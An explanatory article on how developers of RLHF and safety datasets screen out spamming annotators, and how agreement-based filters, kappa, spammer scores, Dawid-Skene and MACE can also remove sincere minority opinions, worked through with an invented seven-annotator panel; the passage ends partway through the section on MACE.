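# Removing unreliable annotators without removing minority opinions

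## How human labels are collected and why annotators disagree

Data annotators are paid to label items such as images, sentences or chatbot replies so that engineers can train and test AI systems on them. Annotators who work on chatbots produce two main kinds of data. Preference data record which of two or more model responses an annotator prefers, and safety data record whether a text or model response is harmful, or how harmful it is. Annotators often label the same item differently. Some may be clicking without reading, while others may hold a minority opinion, meaning a sincere, considered label that differs from the one most annotators give. Developers want to remove the first group and have good reason to keep the second, but both groups disagree with the other annotators, which is the usual sign of an unreliable annotator.

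### From a label to a trained model

The standard method of collecting preference data took shape with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The team hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked them to rank the responses. Each ranking was split into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 comparisons. The team then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. To save money, they had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so there was usually no second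 ranking to check a careless one against.

Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. If seven of ten annotators prefer A, the gap that best fits their labels is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, which gives B a 30% chance of being preferred. If the developer first replaces all ten labels with the majority's choice, every label favors A, and the fit keeps improving as the gap grows.

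In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, to train a model to predict helpfulness from one combined score per response. The model's scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one and 1.22 points when they were split. Training on every individual label narrowed the gaps, but the standard models remained poor at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones. The procedure is generally called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), it assumes that each person has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal when people disagree.

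Safety data are usually used to train a safety classifier, a model that labels prompts and responses safe or unsafe so that a developer can block the unsafe ones. For NVIDIA's Aegis2.0 dataset, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had 12 annotators give each item at least three labels. The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. The developers settled the rest by majority vote, giving each item the label most of its annotators chose, and trained the classifier on the result. Because annotators judged whole conversations, "unsafe" could refer to the user's request even when the chatbot had refused it. For those conversations, Ghosh and colleagues used three language models to judge the response separately.

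Language models now supply many preference labels too, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset that people and models built together. But more than 6,400 human annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on the dataset that Wang, Zeng and colleagues released in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). The paper also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data.

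### Majority vote and agreement on a small panel

In an invented example, seven annotators each mark ten chatbot replies as safe (S) or unsafe (U). A, B and C are careful and have similar views of what is safe. M is just as careful but stricter. N is also sincere but finds harm only in replies that A, B and C consider harmless. F is a fixed spammer, who marks everything safe without reading it, and R is a random spammer, whose labels are unrelated to the replies.

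| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | U | U | U | S | S | S | S | S | S | S |
| M | U | U | U | U | U | U | S | S | S | S |
| N | S | S | S | U | U | U | S | S | S | S |
| F | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S |
| R | S | U | S | U | U | S | U | S | S | S |
| Number of U marks | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
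| Majority vote | U | U | U | S | S | S | S | S | S | S |

The majority vote matches the labels from A, B and C. Replies 4 and 5 each received three "unsafe" labels out of seven and reply 10 received none, but all three replies enter the training data as "safe".

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. A and M agree on replies 1 to 3 and 7 to 10, seven out of ten, so their observed agreement is 0.70. Some of that would arise by luck, because both of them mark many replies safe. Kappa corrects for it:

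kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Expected agreement is how often two people would agree if they kept their own rates of "unsafe" marks but assigned them at random. A marks 3 in 10 unsafe and M marks 6 in 10. By chance they would both choose "unsafe" with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and both choose "safe" with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so expected agreement is 0.46. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

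This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two people. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Fleiss' kappa for larger groups when everyone sees every item, and a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, when not everyone does.

Real projects get values close to the 0.44 for two careful people. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.45 if every comparison had two equally popular answers and no ties. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports 0.55 for safe-or-harmful labels on prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, a selection that almost guarantees borderline cases.

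High agreement does not make labels right. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by violence, using rules written with agreement in mind. The rules produced agreement, but they also put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same class as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Intra-annotator agreement measures how often one annotator gives the same label when shown the same item again. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues for measuring both intra-annotator and inter-annotator agreement, since together they can help separate sources of disagreement that look identical in a single round of labels.

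### Where developers screen annotators

Developers can screen annotators before, during or after the work. Before the work, they can require annotators to pass a qualification test. Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' answers with their own, both on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank responses, and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. A candidate with a different but considered idea of what is sensitive would lose marks, just as an inattentive one would. The test also did not clearly make annotators more consistent. A second group of contractors, who never took it, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened group, although the comparison was not designed to test the screening.

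Other entry conditions concern a person's background. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming ones. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, admitted only people whose first or primary language matched that of the text. It also required high approval rates, which might exclude workers whose answers earlier clients had rejected as unusual.

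While annotators are labeling, developers can mix in gold questions, whose answers are fixed in advance, and attention checks, which anyone who reads them will get right. They can also inspect samples of the labels. The Aegis2.0 team, for example, split its data into 11 portions and audited 10–15% of each.

After annotators finish, dataset builders can delete single labels, whole items or everything a given annotator produced. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five judgements per pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and kept the three judgements closest to one another. If those three spanned more than two points, they dropped the pair. In their example, a pair has scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. If the scores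 had been 2, 2, 1 and −3, they would have kept the pair and removed only the −3, whatever the annotator's reason for giving it.

Weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily, rose from 0.489 on the raw judgements to 0.843 after these two steps. It reached 0.878 after the team also discarded pairs whose average rounded to zero. The rule keeps whichever labels agree, so some rise was inevitable and the higher figure is not evidence that the deleted labels were careless. *HelpSteer2* (2024) covers the helpfulness ratings for the same collection. Its developers removed about 10% of samples for excessive disagreement, but acknowledged that annotators can differ because of subjectivity or individual preference as well as misunderstanding.

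Removing an annotator can also change the majority label. On the panel, replies 1 and 3 are "unsafe" by four votes to three, and M casts one of the four. Removing M for disagreeing with the majority on replies 4 to 6 would leave replies 1 and 3 tied, with two spammers among the opposing voters.

### Four causes of a deviating label

An annotator's label may differ from the rest because the annotator is not doing the task at all, often to earn more by clicking faster. Annotators who are trying also make mistakes. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. When the researchers talked about errors, they more often meant tiredness, or shortcuts such as judging a text by its keywords, than attempts to game the system. Annotators can also misread the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in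 *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of annotators who judge the whole exchange when they should judge only the chatbot's response.

The third cause of disagreement is a problem with the item or its instructions. In another of Oesterling and colleagues' examples, a rule against offensive language leaves it unclear whether a teacher may quote such language. Harvey and colleagues distinguish unclear instructions from data that lack the information needed for an answer, but "ambiguous item" covers both here.

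Two people can also understand both the item and the instructions and still disagree about what is harmful or good. The instructions determine how much of this disagreement is allowed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose developers told annotators to give their own opinions instead of applying an outside standard. Under that instruction, an unusual preference breaks no rule.

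The last two causes are hard to separate. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying a vague safety rule requires deciding whose idea of harm it should express. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) instead draws the main distinction between errors, such as lapses of attention, and plausible variation, whether it comes from the item or the person.

Two groups of researchers have tried to count the causes of disagreement by reading disputed items. For *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a linguist reviewed 1,056 tweets on which one of five annotators had disagreed with the other four about whether the text was offensive. The linguist attributed 703 of the disagreements to subjectivity, 201 to ambiguity, 142 to missing information and only 10 to sloppy work. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators had opposed preferences on 39%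 of the response pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, and traced most of these disagreements to factors such as length, format or an underspecified prompt.

These counts are good evidence that reasonable people could disagree about the labels, but much weaker evidence of how carefully the annotators worked. The tweets came from a project that had already excluded low-quality annotators, and a second linguist's classification of a sample agreed only moderately with the first's (kappa 0.591). More important, the linguist could recognise sloppiness only where a label was plainly wrong for the text. A random click on a tweet about Donald Trump looks like a political opinion. Zhang and colleagues' ten categories include none for annotators who did not read the answers, so a random choice between a long answer and a short one would probably be classified as a preference about length.

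The panel shows why reading an item more closely would not explain a dissenting label. N, F and R all marked reply 1 safe, against the majority. N read it and saw no harm, F marks everything safe, and R clicked at random. Someone with N's views or F's habits would always mark reply 1 safe, so the label doesn't change the odds between those two explanations. Someone clicking at random with even odds would mark it safe half the time, so the label doubles the odds of N's explanation against R's, which is weak evidence if we already suspected random clicking. A slip by someone who normally agrees with A would also produce the same label.

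The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Harvey and colleagues would retrain or remove annotators who make errors, and rewrite instructions that are ambiguous. They also cite research on annotation managers who often treated all low-agreement labels as errors, and who rejected and refused to pay for the work of many annotators. If the items were ambiguous, the next group of annotators would have had the same difficulty.

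## Spam and minority opinion: two kinds of annotator who stand out

Developers who want to remove only spammers, the annotators who aren't doing the work, first have to define the term. Researchers have defined it in several ways, and the choice of definition changes which annotators are removed.

### Who counts as a spammer

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, give the most exact definition. They describe each annotator by two rates. For safety labels, sensitivity (α) is how often the annotator marks truly unsafe items unsafe, and specificity (β) is how often the annotator marks truly safe items safe. A spammer is someone whose answers do not depend on the true label, and who is therefore just as likely to mark a safe item unsafe as an unsafe one. In symbols, α = 1 − β. The spammer score follows from this:

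score = (α + β − 1)²

A spammer scores 0 and a perfect annotator scores 1.

Raykar and Yu describe spammers as annotators, including bots, who label at random, perhaps because they don't look at the items or don't understand the criteria. Their equation also covers someone who marks everything safe, since α = 0 and β = 1 also give a score of 0. The score doesn't depend on intention, so a hard-working but thoroughly confused annotator could count as a spammer too.

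The table below applies the score to the invented panel of seven annotators, using the majority vote in place of the true label. Raykar and Yu's algorithm also starts from the majority vote, then refines its estimates.

| Annotator | Matches the majority | α | β | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M (careful, stricter) | 7 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
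| N (sincere, sees harm elsewhere) | 4 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| R (random spammer) | 5 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| F (fixed spammer) | 7 of 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

M and F match the majority equally often, but only F has a score of 0, so the score distinguishes them when a simple count of matches would not. N's result is negative before squaring, because N tends to say the opposite of the majority. Raykar and Yu call such people malicious annotators. They would not remove N, because an algorithm can learn to reverse the labels. It would then treat N's "safe" on reply 1 as evidence that the reply is unsafe, even though N thinks it is safe.

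Now suppose another sincere annotator objects only to medical advice, which appears in replies 1, 4 and 7. This person would score 0.002, lower than the random clicker, because their answers hardly depend on how the majority labeled the replies, even though they do depend on what the replies say. If a developer has only the majority vote to compare answers against, they cannot use this score to distinguish an opinion unrelated to the majority's from random clicking.

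Other researchers define spammers by their motives. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Rothwell and colleagues the view that spammers act intentionally and produce repeated patterns as they try to finish quickly. A developer who followed this definition would remove F and keep the confused annotator, but might miss R because random clicks leave no obvious pattern.

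Nobody can observe an intention directly, so Rothwell, Elshenawy and colleagues (2015), in *Controlling quality and handling fraud in large scale crowdsourcing speech data collections*, looked for outward signs of it among workers who checked whether recordings matched a written text. They combined gold questions, rules about the expected distribution of answers and monitoring of each worker's activity over time. A recording either matches its text or doesn't, so an odd distribution of answers is reasonable grounds for suspicion. On the panel, however, M would look odd for a good reason, having given twice as many "unsafe" marks as A.

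Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, started from what workers actually did. They paid 1,000 people $0.20 each to complete a 34-question survey with simple attention checks in it. Of these, 432 failed at least one check, and another 233 passed but gave some flawed answers. Five experts read the responses of all 665 and sorted them into five types, with some workers in two:

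- Fast deceivers typed gibberish or pasted the same text into several boxes. They made up nearly 60% of those who failed a check.
- Smart deceivers gave irrelevant answers in the correct format, such as "one, two, three" when the survey asked for keywords.
- Rule breakers answered the question but ignored part of the instructions, for example by giving fewer than the five keywords requested.
- Ineligible workers did not meet the conditions for taking part.
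- "Gold standard preys" gave valid answers throughout and still failed a check, apparently through a lapse of attention.

No single test therefore separates honest workers from cheats. At least 47 of the 233 workers who passed the checks but gave flawed answers were smart deceivers, whom the experts considered cheats. A developer who removed everyone who failed the checks would have kept these deceivers and lost the gold standard preys. With this typology, a developer would remove both kinds of deceiver and could retrain the rule breakers.

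The experts agreed closely on the types (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94), but they were reading free text, in which gibberish is easy to spot. A click on "safe" provides much less evidence. Gadiraju and colleagues warn that a respondent's intent can't be determined from a response alone.

### Opinions and rules

A minority opinion is legitimate if the annotator has read the item, understood the question and given the answer they believe. The answer doesn't have to be correct, decent or shared by anyone else. Whether a developer should train on it is a separate question that depends on what they set out to collect.

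In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive tasks, which collect annotators' own opinions as a survey does, from prescriptive tasks, which ask annotators to apply one view that the developer has written down in guidelines. A social media company that needs a classifier for its content policy wants prescriptive labels, so a sincere label can still be wrong. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, and would spoil the data by deleting unusual answers.

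To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. They asked the descriptive group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition.

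| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

A short definition made no difference, which suggests that people fall back on their own views unless the rules are thorough.

The agreement figures also give a rough limit on the number of random clickers. Two random clickers in a group of 20 would appear in 37 of the 190 possible pairs and match their partner about half the time. Even if the other 18 people agreed on everything, average agreement would be only about 90%. The prescriptive group did better than that, so it probably contained no more than one random clicker. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, the descriptive group is unlikely to have had many more, and most of its disagreement must have had another cause. The calculation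 would miss a spammer who always chose the more common answer, and detailed guidelines may also have made people concentrate harder. Still, a developer who had seen only the kappa of 0.20 might well have blamed the annotators.

Röttger and colleagues argue that disagreement on a prescriptive task means that annotators have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and either problem is worth fixing. On a descriptive task, they argue, disagreement may be a difference of belief or a mistake, so kappa can't measure how well annotators are working. Screening annotators by agreement is therefore least useful in the tasks where minority opinions matter most.

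Kraus and Kroll think developers can't avoid the problem by writing rules for everything. They place tasks on a scale. Tasks at one end have an observable answer, such as counting the words in a document, and disagreement about them is noise. Guidelines can define tasks in the middle well, but some real ambiguity remains, as in labeling an unclear image. Tasks at the far end, such as identifying sexist language, require annotators to draw on their own background and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll argue that exhaustive rules for this last kind of task can fail, as the rules for classifying television violence did. Röttger and colleagues would accept that risk if a developer needs one consistent policy, provided the policy is written down where others can challenge it. They are more critical of datasets whose makers never chose between capturing a range of opinion and applying a single rule, because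 the labels then represent neither.

### Four hard cases

An annotator who misreads the rules, for example by judging the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's reply, may be sincere. The label is still wrong, but the annotator needs correcting rather than removing. Such errors are probably common on open platforms, where Rothwell, Carter and colleagues found that most workers did not read even very brief instructions (*Job Complexity and User Attention in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*). *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. An annotator who cites the wrong rule has probably misread the instructions, while one who cites the right rule and reaches an unusual conclusion may be dissenting.

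An annotator may recognise a slur that the others have never come across, and so mark a post as hateful when the others see it as harmless. By the definition above, this label is a minority opinion, but it is better informed than the majority's and would be correct under any rule against slurs.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, explain how a developer might discard minority opinions. In statistics, a biased annotator is one whose labels are far from the average, but in ordinary speech "biased" means prejudiced. A developer who confuses the two meanings will treat distance from the average as a personal failing, even though the average itself may reflect ignorance or prejudice. They cite interviews in which machine learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise.

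Small panels make this worse. If one annotator in 20 knows the slur, a random panel of three has about a 14% chance of including at least one who does, and less than a 1% chance of including the two needed for a majority.

An annotator with a hateful view is harder to deal with. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites a study by Roussos and Dovidio in which people with more anti-Black prejudice were less likely to see hate speech against Black people as a hate crime and tended to invoke freedom of speech. An annotator like this may read every post closely and answer honestly, in which case the opinion is legitimate in the narrow sense that it is not spam. It belongs in a survey of what the public considers hateful, and removing it would make the public look more tolerant than it is. But if the task is to apply a policy's definition of hate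 speech, a label based on that opinion is an error.

Preference data for a commercial chatbot often fall between a survey of opinions and a policy, and the developer has to decide which opinions the product should reflect. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues observe that developers rarely state the limits they set on those opinions. They recommend stating them before labeling begins, since people can't contest limits that nobody has written down. Stating them also matters in practice because an annotator who excuses a slur and one who is alone in recognising a slur can be equally far from the majority, so a developer who relies on a quality filter to exclude the first may well lose the second.

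Finally, an annotator may be the only dissenter in a group. This is very weak evidence of anything, because even a fairly common minority opinion will often have only one holder on a small panel. If a fifth of all annotators hold a view, a random panel of five will contain exactly one of them 41% of the time, more often than it will contain none (33%) or two (20%). A developer needs many more than five people to find out how common the opinion is.

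### The case for treating minority labels as errors

On some tasks, the majority is the best guide to the truth. Suppose each annotator has a 20% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, independently of the others. The majority of three annotators will be wrong about 10% of the time, the majority of five about 6%, and the majority of eleven just over 1%. Dissenting labels are then nearly all mistakes, and developers who can predict which labels will dissent can avoid paying for them.

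Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, develop this argument for image annotation. Their main experiment used street scenes filmed from cars. Annotators looked at small sections of each image and answered questions such as whether the object was a human or a statue. The 94 annotators gave more than a million responses, taking an average of 0.9 seconds each. Only 4.2% of the responses were "minority reports", meaning that the annotator disagreed with the majority or answered "can't solve".

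The team built a model to predict minority reports from the image, the annotator and the time the annotator had been working without a break. All three helped in this dataset, although the image's ambiguity mattered more than the annotator's identity. They then simulated a policy of cancelling planned responses that were likely to end up in the minority, using a simpler version of the model that left out working time and was refitted every hour. The policy cancelled 35% of responses, which would have saved about 92 hours of work, and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. Cancelling the same share of responses at random changed more of the labels.

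This is a strong result for this kind of task. Whether an image shows a pedestrian doesn't depend on the annotator's politics, and fatigue is a plausible cause of error for someone answering a question every second. But the 99.9% measures agreement with the original majority vote, not with an independent check of the images. The policy also cancelled responses only where at least three people had already answered with little disagreement. After three or four answers, a single dissent was enough to keep the remaining responses from being cancelled. Most of the labels that stayed the same were therefore never in much doubt.

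The filtering affected annotators unevenly. At the 35% setting, 68 of 87 annotators had some of their work removed, and nine had more than half of it removed. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a response can be informative even when it disagrees with the majority, and they present their reliance on the majority label as a working assumption.

That premise fails when people differ about values. Suppose 40% of annotators sincerely consider a reply harmful. Their view would win a vote among three random annotators 35% of the time, but a vote among eleven only 25% of the time. Extra annotators make the labels on the street scenes more accurate, but here they mostly make it more likely that the data will omit the minority's view.

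### What the DICES raters disagreed about

Measuring a minority of that size takes a large panel, and most safety datasets have three to five labels per item. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more. They built two sets of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the larger set, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. For the smaller set, DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The team recruited these 123 people to balance three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups.

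Everyone who rated the smaller set answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last response. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. A single "yes" made that person's overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

After the work was finished, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, citing suspicious speed and giving every conversation the same label. To judge speed, they looked at how often a rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds. Neither criterion involves disagreeing with other people, so M and N would have been kept if they had worked at a normal pace. The speed test could remove sincere raters who read quickly, but it is hard to imagine a sincere opinion that gives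 all 350 of these conversations the same label. The published data include the 19 removed raters, so researchers have since been able to use DICES to test spam filters.

Subtracting the final counts from the original ones shows that the team removed 14 of 61 men (23%) and 5 of 62 women (8%). They also removed 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 white raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between men and women only about one time in 40, though comparing several groups makes finding such a gap more likely. The counts don't show whether more of the men were careless or the criteria removed some careful men.

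Aroyo and colleagues compared how far members of each racial group agreed with one another among the 104 people who remained, and the results depended on the measure. Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Measures of this kind can easily diverge. If a group says "safe" to nearly everything, its most popular answer will have a large share, but much of that agreement would arise by chance. A developer who screened each group by agreement could therefore reach different conclusions about whose ratings were reliable, depending on the measure.

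A trust and safety specialist labeled each of the 350 conversations, and five others verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. On that 30%, any rater who answered "unsafe" disagreed with the majority but agreed with the experts. The team had deliberately chosen difficult conversations, so that share would probably be lower for ordinary ones. But a developer who had removed the strictest raters for disagreeing with the majority would have moved the data further from the experts' judgement.

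Other research links disagreement more directly to people's backgrounds. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. These patterns don't hold everywhere. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* describes one hate speech study in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation were poor predictors of disagreement, and another in which race helped predict it but gender and education did not. In the second study, knowing whether annotators considered toxic content online a problem helped a great deal. Confirming that a filter removes equal shares of men and women, or of each racial group, therefore doesn't show that it spares minority opinions, since the dissenters may be spread across all the groups.

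Even with 104 ratings per conversation, Aroyo and colleagues could not fully separate sincere differences from rater error or badly designed questions, and they leave this to future work.

### What a single label leaves out

Developers who keep every annotator still lose minority opinions if they reduce each item's labels to one. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cite evidence that this distorts real datasets. One study found that majority voting moves the estimated average away from the population's true average, because the ratings it discards are not a random sample. Another found that combined labels disproportionately match those of white annotators. Models trained on such labels often poorly predict how divided people will be.

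Those findings are about labeled data in general. The most direct evidence for reward models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that models trained on combined scores gave very different rewards to responses that annotators disagreed about.

The size of that gap affects what the chatbot learns. Developers usually penalise a chatbot during training for moving too far from its original behavior. In the standard formulation, the best the chatbot can then do is to give each response with a probability proportional to

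original probability × e^(reward / b)

where b is the strength of the penalty. Take two responses that were equally likely at the start, and let b be 1. If annotators prefer the direct response to the cautious one by seven to three and the developer keeps every label, the reward gap is again 0.85, and the trained chatbot gives the direct response 70% of the time. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the gap can grow to 4 or more, and the direct response appears at least 98% of the time.

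Keeping the individual labels is not enough. With a weaker penalty (b = 0.1), the chatbot would give the direct response more than 99.9% of the time even with the smaller gap. A single reward also cannot show who prefers what. If 70% of people always prefer direct responses and 30% always prefer cautious ones, the pooled labels look the same as if everyone preferred the direct response 70% of the time. A chatbot that is nearly always direct would disappoint the same 30% almost every time in the first population, and everyone some of the time in the second.

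Pooling can also hide a solution that would please both sides. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues give the example of one annotator who prefers a response because it is not discriminatory and another who prefers the alternative because it is concise. If the developer records only their votes, the two preferences cancel out. If the developer also asked for their reasons, it would learn that both annotators would be happy with a concise, non-discriminatory response.

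## Scoring annotators by how well they agree with others

A developer looking for unreliable annotators often has only the labels to work with. Several methods use those labels to give each annotator a single score without an answer key, and all of them reward some form of agreement with others. Fleisig and colleagues describe how a developer can filter annotators by ranking them on such a score and removing a chosen number from the bottom.

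### Counting matches

The simplest score is the share of items on which an annotator matches the majority vote. On the invented panel, N and R have the fewest matches, so a developer who drops the two lowest scorers removes the sincere annotator N and the random spammer R but keeps the fixed spammer F. Small panels also inflate the score, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority.

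Kappa corrects for matches expected by chance. F always answers "safe" and the majority does so on seven replies, so F's seven matches are all expected by chance and F's kappa is 0. M gets 0.44, which now puts M ahead of F, but R (−0.09) and N (−0.43) are still at the bottom. Over many items, a random spammer's kappa settles near 0, so a strongly negative kappa points to someone who consistently holds a contrary view or has mixed up the two buttons. Dropping the annotators with the lowest kappas first therefore removes the people least likely to be clicking at random.

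Fleisig and colleagues tested a version that compares each annotator with every other annotator and averages the kappas. On the panel, M scores highest with 0.33, just above A, B and C with 0.32, because M partly agrees with both A and N. R gets 0.05, F gets 0 and N gets −0.08. Removing the two lowest scorers now removes N and F and keeps R. Two reasonable ways of using kappa therefore keep different spammers, but both remove N.

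Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other, as "safe" often is. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a task where 95% of the labels are the same. Two annotators who agree on 90% of its items have a kappa of about −0.05.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) points out that dropping the worst outlier always raises agreement among those who remain, however good the outlier's work was. A developer therefore can't use the agreement figure to decide when to stop removing people. The average pair on the panel agrees on 65% of replies. Removing N and R raises that to 76%. M and F then tie for last place, and removing them both raises it to 100%. Over the same steps, the share of "unsafe" marks on replies 4 to 6 falls from 38% to 20% and then to zero.

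### Dawid and Skene: estimating errors and true labels together

A majority vote gives a random click as much weight as a careful answer. To weight the answers better, a developer would need to know how accurate each annotator is, and to know that, the developer would need the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for medical records. Their method estimates both at once, by alternating between them:

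1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth and work out each annotator's error rates, meaning how often they give each label to items of each true category. Work out how common each category is, too.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each true label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For safe and unsafe labels, the error rates are equivalent to the sensitivity and specificity that Raykar and Yu use. In step 3, the method multiplies a category's overall frequency by the rate at which each annotator gives items in that category the label they gave the current item.

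Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which this overrules a majority. With their two categories renamed "unsafe" and "safe", 20% of items are unsafe. Two annotators label an item "unsafe" and a third labels it "safe". The first annotator labels 75% of unsafe items "unsafe", but also 40% of safe ones. The second does so for 65% of unsafe items and 30% of safe ones. The third labels 80% of safe items "safe", and only 10% of unsafe ones.

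unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Dividing each result by their sum gives an 11% chance that the item is unsafe and an 89% chance that it is safe. The two "unsafe" votes together favor that label by about four to one, but safe items are four times as common as unsafe ones, so the votes and the base rate cancel out. That leaves the third annotator's answer, which favors "safe" by eight to one.

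A fixed spammer has no effect on the result of this calculation. If someone labels 90% of both safe and unsafe items "unsafe", their "unsafe" label multiplies both lines by 0.9. A biased annotator can still be useful, because the method learns the bias and allows for it. Like Raykar and Yu's algorithm, it can also reverse the labels of someone who is always wrong. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many annotators are always wrong, the method cannot separate "the truth from the lies".

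On the panel, the method stops after one round. A, B and C match the majority vote on every reply, so step 2 gives them no errors. In step 3, the answers of these three like-minded people out of seven settle every reply, and the new labels are the same as the old ones.

Dawid and Skene's method produces a table of error rates but doesn't rank annotators. *Deep Learning from Crowds* credits Ipeirotis and colleagues with reducing the table to one quality score per worker, which it describes as a way to prune low-quality workers.

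### MACE: a spam switch for every answer

Hovy and colleagues designed MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) with spammers in mind. It is a generative model, which means an imagined procedure for producing the labels, with unknown quantities that a computer then estimates from the real ones. The procedure goes like this:

- Each item has a true label, and every label is equally likely at the start.
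- Each time annotator j answers, a hidden switch determines whether j is spamming on that item. The switch is off with probability θⱼ, which is j's competence score.
- If the switch is off, j gives the true label.
- If the switch is on, j picks a label from a personal spamming pattern, ξⱼ, without regard to the item. The pattern might be "always safe" or an even split.

The computer uses only the answers to estimate the true labels, competence scores and spamming patterns that would make those answers most probable. In the version that performed best, Hovy and colleagues also assumed that competence is usually near 0 or 1, because they thought almost no annotator tries "a little".

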